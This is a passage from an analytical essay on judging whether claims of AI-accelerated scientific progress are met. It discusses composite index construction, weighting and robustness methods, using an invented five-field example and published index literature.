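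Mergers and splits are easier to handle. When two fields merge, the index maker can add their weights, and when one splits, its branches can share its weight. Linking the old list of fields to the new one in the year of the change prevents a jump in the index.

A field that has run out of questions should stay in the index with its level unchanged, because people keep the knowledge it produced. This differs from a price index, where statisticians drop a product when shops stop selling it. Dropping the field would raise the average without any additional progress, because fields that have stopped growing are slow. In the five-field example, removing experimental physics would raise the equal-weight index from 20.7 to 25.5.

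## Judging whether a claim is met, and when to report a profile instead

The overall speed-up in the invented decade ranges from 1.5, when only the slowest field counts, to 47, when a high level in one field can fully make up for a low level in another. Anyone who sees these results before choosing a rule can pick the one that gives the verdict they want. A fair test of a compression claim therefore requires fixing the rules before the period starts and then checking how much the verdict depends on them.

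### A procedure for testing a claim

The OECD handbook on indices sets out ten steps, from defining the thing to measure through to presenting the results. For a compression claim, six are enough:

1. State what the index is for.
2. Before the period starts, fix the fields, their baseline paths, the weights, the rule of combination and the rule for updating the weights.
3. When the period ends, estimate each field's speed-up, with a range.
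4. Compute the index.
5. Vary every choice, and note which ones change the verdict.
6. Report the verdict, the range and the separate speed-ups.

An index's purpose comes first because it narrows the later choices. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, describes indices that lack one, which he calls "mashups". Their makers can choose the components and weights freely because no theory guides the choice. In 2010, *Newsweek* published a mashup that ranked Finland as the world's best country without making clear what "best" meant. Finland falls to 17th if health gets all the weight, and China rises from 66th to 13th if economic dynamism does. Nobody can say which ranking is right without knowing what the index was supposed to measure.

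People also make compression claims for different purposes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use theirs to warn that new technologies would force governments into hasty decisions. In their thought experiment, history runs ten times faster and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. A century of weapons research in a decade would matter for that warning even if every other field stood still, so the speed-up of the most dangerous fields is more relevant than any average. A patients' organisation would want an index that gives medicine most of the weight.

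The baseline paths have to be written down before the decade starts, because experts who have just seen a problem solved may find it hard to say how long it would otherwise have taken. It should also be clear whether the baseline includes the AI tools that scientists already use, since leaving them out would make the same decade look faster. Nobody can list in advance the fields that AI will create, but people can agree beforehand on how to add them, for example as branches of existing fields.

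How to update the weights depends on the index's purpose. The OECD handbook accepts constant weights for tracking how a set of variables changes over time, but says the weights should change if the index is meant to set priorities. It also helps to set a date after which revised data no longer count. Ravallion reports that an evaluation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index found 2,200 changes to data posted in 2007, and that these changes moved 48 countries by ten places or more.

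A drawback of fixing the rules early is that the panel may later decide that a weight was a mistake. It can then publish the results under both the original and revised rules, so that readers can see what the revision changed.

For the fifth step, the OECD handbook recommends uncertainty analysis to show how far the index could move and sensitivity analysis to show which choice moves it most. It suggests adding and dropping variables, allowing for errors in the data, and trying other scales, weights and types of average. Tests of a scientific progress index should also include other baseline paths. The handbook warns that these checks can't fix a badly defined index, which may be robust and still measure the wrong thing.

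### The five fields under four rules

The table applies the four main rules to the invented speed-ups, first with equal weights and then with the panel's weights, which give biomedicine half the total weight. The third rule combines the levels the fields have reached, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and converts the result into baseline years per calendar year.

| Rule | Equal weights | Panel's weights |
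|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of speed-ups | 20.7 | 10.35 |
| Geometric mean of speed-ups | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Combined levels, elasticity 0.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Harmonic mean of speed-ups | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Two of the eight results reach 10, and both use the arithmetic mean. The rules measure different things, such as how much progress ten years brought or how long a fixed list of research would take, so the claim doesn't fail just because six results fall short of 10.

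The speed-ups are also uncertain. Under all four rules, the index rises when any field's speed-up rises, so it is lowest when every speed-up is at the bottom of its range and highest when every one is at the top. If each true speed-up could be a quarter lower or higher than its estimate, the 20.7 ranges from 15.5 to 25.9 and still passes. The 10.35 ranges from 7.8 to 12.9 and the 9.7 from 7.3 to 12.1, so either could pass or fail. The other five results fail even at the top of their ranges.

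### Why every index lies between the slowest and the fastest field

In some decades, none of these choices would matter. Take any rule with two properties:

- Raising one field's speed-up never lowers the index.
- If every field has the same speed-up, the index equals that speed-up.

Let a be the speed-up of the slowest field and b that of the fastest. Now imagine lowering every field to a. By the first property, the index can't rise, and by the second, it ends at a. The original index was therefore at least a. Raising every field to b shows in the same way that the index was at most b. So

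a ≤ index ≤ b

A weighted mean of the fields' speed-ups always lies between the lowest and the highest, because its weights are never negative and sum to 1. The median and the minimum also stay within that range. If every field reaches a speed-up of 10, the claim is therefore met under any of these rules and any weights, and if no field does, it fails. The choice of rule or weights can change the result only in a decade when some fields reach 10 and others don't.

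In such a mixed decade, unrestricted weights can always change the verdict. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that one set of scores beats another under every possible weighting only if it is at least as high on every component. Their proof puts all the weight on one component at a time, which in the example gives results from 1.5 to 60.

Foster and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, a comparison that holds on every component still holds after each component's scale is stretched or squeezed, as long as higher values stay higher. To show that a claim is clearly met, mathematicians would therefore only have to judge whether their field had passed the point it would otherwise have reached in a hundred years. They wouldn't have to judge by how much, which is harder in a field with no natural unit.

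Two of the methods described earlier can break the bounds. An index of levels stays within them if every field's level grows by the same percentage in a baseline year, as in the example with 1.25%. But suppose one of two equally weighted fields grows 0.5% in a baseline year and the other 2%, and each completes 110 baseline years. With an elasticity of 0.5, the total rises 2.9-fold. Converting that at 1.25% a year gives only 85 baseline years, so the decade fails even though both fields passed. Comparing the total with its own baseline path, which combines the two fields' ordinary growth, fixes this because that path takes 110 years to reach 2.9.

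A linked index whose weights change for outside reasons is the other exception. Each step of the index lies between the slowest and fastest fields for that step, but the total for the decade can fall outside the range of the fields' totals. In the example of geology and astronomy, each field advanced fourfold, which is 111 baseline years at 1.25%, but the linked total was 155 baseline years if geology advanced first and 67 if astronomy did.

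### Three verdicts

A test that can only answer yes or no forces an answer on the mixed cases. It would be better to agree in advance on a range of acceptable choices and allow three verdicts:

- Met, if the index reaches the threshold under every acceptable choice.
- Not met, if it reaches the threshold under none of them.
- Depends on stated choices, if it reaches the threshold under some of them. The verdict should then name the choices that decide it.

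The choice of weights is the hardest to limit. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest that people who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a minimum and a maximum for each component. They reject putting all the weight on one component, because an index should reflect several. For a compression claim, an index of mathematics alone would no longer measure science as a whole.

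Their method needs only a few calculations. Every set of weights within the limits is a mixture of extreme sets, so a verdict that holds for all the extreme sets holds for every set within the limits. If each of the five fields must have between 10% and 30%, an extreme set gives 30% to two fields, 20% to one and 10% to two. There are 30 such sets. The index is lowest when the slowest fields get the most weight and highest when the fastest fields do.

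The table shows the results for those limits and for looser ones of 2% and 50%, the smallest and largest weights the panel chose. The last column gives the share of all possible sets of weights for which the index reaches 10, if every set is equally likely.

| Rule | Each weight 10% to 30% | Each weight 2% to 50% | Share of all weightings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.3 to 29.2: met | 4.5 to 43.5: depends | 90% |
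| Geometric mean | 5.5 to 17.2: depends | 2.7 to 37.4: depends | 48% |
| Combined levels, elasticity 0.5 | 5.4 to 12.0: depends | 3.0 to 24.5: depends | 29% |
| Harmonic mean | 3.3 to 7.6: not met | 2.2 to 22.8: depends | 8% |

With the narrower limits, the same decade gets all three verdicts, depending on the rule. With the wider limits, every rule gives the third verdict. Limits wide enough to include everyone's preferred weights therefore leave the claim undecided, and the method is useful only if the purpose of the index rules out some weights. The shares in the last column are not the probability that the claim is true, because they count a weighting that gives mathematics 80% the same as an even one.

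Foster and colleagues offer a way to measure how secure a verdict is. Keep part of the original weighting and let the rest go wherever it would do most damage to the result. The largest share that can move without reversing the verdict is

A / (A + B)

where A is the margin by which the index passes and B is how far the slowest field falls below the threshold. For the arithmetic mean with equal weights, A is 10.7 and B is 8.5, so 56% of the weight could move to experimental physics before the decade failed. With the panel's weights, A is only 0.35, and the figure is 4%. Working with logarithms gives the equivalent for the geometric mean. With equal weights, its verdict of 9.7 would flip if just 1.6% of the weight moved to mathematics.

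Real indices often fail such tests. In the working-paper version of their study, Seth and McGillivray (2016) applied their method to changes in countries' Human Development Index and found that more than two-thirds of the improvements between 1980 and 2013 did not hold up under the alternative weights. Changes over time are a closer parallel to a compression claim than a ranking of countries in a single year.

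Index makers often use a weaker check, showing that two versions of an index are highly correlated. Ravallion gives an example in which this would have been misleading. The World Bank allocates cheap loans to poor countries partly by an index that gives most of its weight to governance. Across 77 countries, this index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but the weights still matter because the amount lent per person rises steeply with the index. Ravallion estimates that the heavier weight on governance raised the allocations of 16 countries by at least 20% and cut those of 15 others by at least 20%. A threshold of 10 can turn small differences into large ones in the same way.

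### One number or a profile

A profile lists the speed-up of each field without combining them. It needs a list of fields and their baseline paths, but no weights, average or elasticity. The OECD handbook quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe on the split between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators believe a single figure can capture something real and will get attention from journalists and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of separate measures, because they consider the weights arbitrary.

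One reason to report a single number is that few people will remember thirty speed-ups. The handbook also lists ease of interpretation among the main advantages of an index. *Composite indices of development* (2013) accepts that a portfolio of separate indicators is informative and necessary, but argues that people also need a summary measure.

A single number also makes forecasts comparable. The AI Impacts survey left respondents to decide what the total meant. If a question instead specified the fields, their weights and the rule for combining them, forecasters who gave different probabilities would be disagreeing about the future of science rather than about what the question means.

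Policy triggers also need a definite condition. For example, a government might promise to review its drug-approval rules once research passes a certain pace. The condition could be a value of the index or part of a profile, such as a tenfold speed-up in biomedicine. The biomedicine condition would work better for this policy, because a breakthrough in topology could raise the index but is no reason to review drug approvals.

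A trigger also gives people a reason to influence the index. Ravallion recalls a minister whose president had told him to do something quickly about the country's low rank for ease of doing business. A few simple legal changes improved the rank markedly, though the minister admitted they would probably have no significant effect on development. Research agencies under similar pressure could fund whichever field raised the index most cheaply. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, that would be the field that gained the most baseline years per dollar, even if it was already far ahead.

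The strongest argument for a profile is that an average can hide a slow field. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement gives Finland and Japan similar scores, 74 and 70, although Finland scores 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment in science, while Japan scores 100 and 36. An average of the five fields can hide differences in the same way. A decade in which every field sped up 9.7 times would have the same geometric mean as the example decade, but it would give patients 97 baseline years of biomedical progress instead of 40.

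Anyone who wants to act on the result also needs the separate figures. Ravallion imagines a government that can give each district either cash or better services. If it relied on a combined poverty score, it would send some services to districts that already have good ones and need income. A science funder choosing between trial sites and a particle accelerator has a similar problem, because an index of 10.35 doesn't show what each field lacks.

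A profile doesn't remove the trade-offs, though. Readers who want to know whether science as a whole had a good decade will average the figures in their heads, with weights that nobody can check. The list of fields still influences them, since ten rows of biomedicine make the same decade look slower than one row does. Ravallion doesn't want to abandon indices, as his examples might suggest he does. He wants their makers to reveal the trade-offs and test them. He also praises the website of the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets visitors set their own weights and see what changes.

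The choice between a number and a profile can depend on the results. If every field is on the same side of 10, a single number does little harm, because every reasonable index will be on that side too. If the fields are split and the index's purpose doesn't determine the weights, the profile should come first, with the index and its range as a supplement. For the five fields, a fair report could read: "Mathematics and computer science made far more than a century of progress. Materials and chemistry made 80 baseline years of progress, biomedicine 40 and experimental physics 15. The average speed-up is above 10 if gains in one field can fully make up for shortfalls in another and each field has 10% to 30% of the weight."

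### Wording a claim so that someone can judge it

"A century of progress in a decade" leaves nearly all of these choices open, and the broad meaning of "technological progress" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes it even harder to say what would count as failure. Three more precise versions are possible:

| Version of the claim | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Every listed field makes at least 100 baseline years of progress in ten years | Not met, since two of the five do |
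| Fields that receive at least half of research spending each make at least 100 baseline years | Not met, since the two fields that do receive about 7% of spending |
| With weights that a named panel has published in advance, the decade's average speed-up is at least 10 | Met at 10.35, but with almost no margin |

The first version is the literal reading of the claim. It needs no weights, and even a huge speed-up in mathematics can't make up for a slow field. It is probably too strict for most purposes, because the claim could fail over one small field that has to wait for a large instrument. A critic could also add such a field to the list to make the claim fail, so the list has to be final before the decade starts.

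The second version tolerates some slow fields because it requires only that the weighted median speed-up be at least 10. It ignores how far a field is past that threshold, so mathematics counts the same at 33 as at 100, and the most uncertain estimates hardly matter. The result depends on the fields near the threshold and on how "spending" is defined. The 7% comes from American universities, where biomedicine receives about 84% of spending across the five fields, so with those weights biomedicine decides the claim by itself. With equal weights, the two fast fields hold 40% of the total, and the claim would be met if the speed-up in materials and chemistry rose from 8 to 10.

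The third version allows fast fields to make up for slow ones, so it comes closest to what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by an average. It is also the easiest to dispute afterwards. The panel's disagreement over how to split the weight between computer science and biomedicine would alone change the verdict to "depends on stated choices". A careful version would publish both the weights and their limits.

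A claim about a single field needs no weights between fields. The least demanding version of Amodei's forecast for biology is 50 years of progress in 10, a speed-up of 5. In the example, biomedicine speeds up by 4 and makes 40 years of progress, so the forecast is not met. But the 40 may itself be an average of unequal parts, in which case biomedicine would need its own profile.
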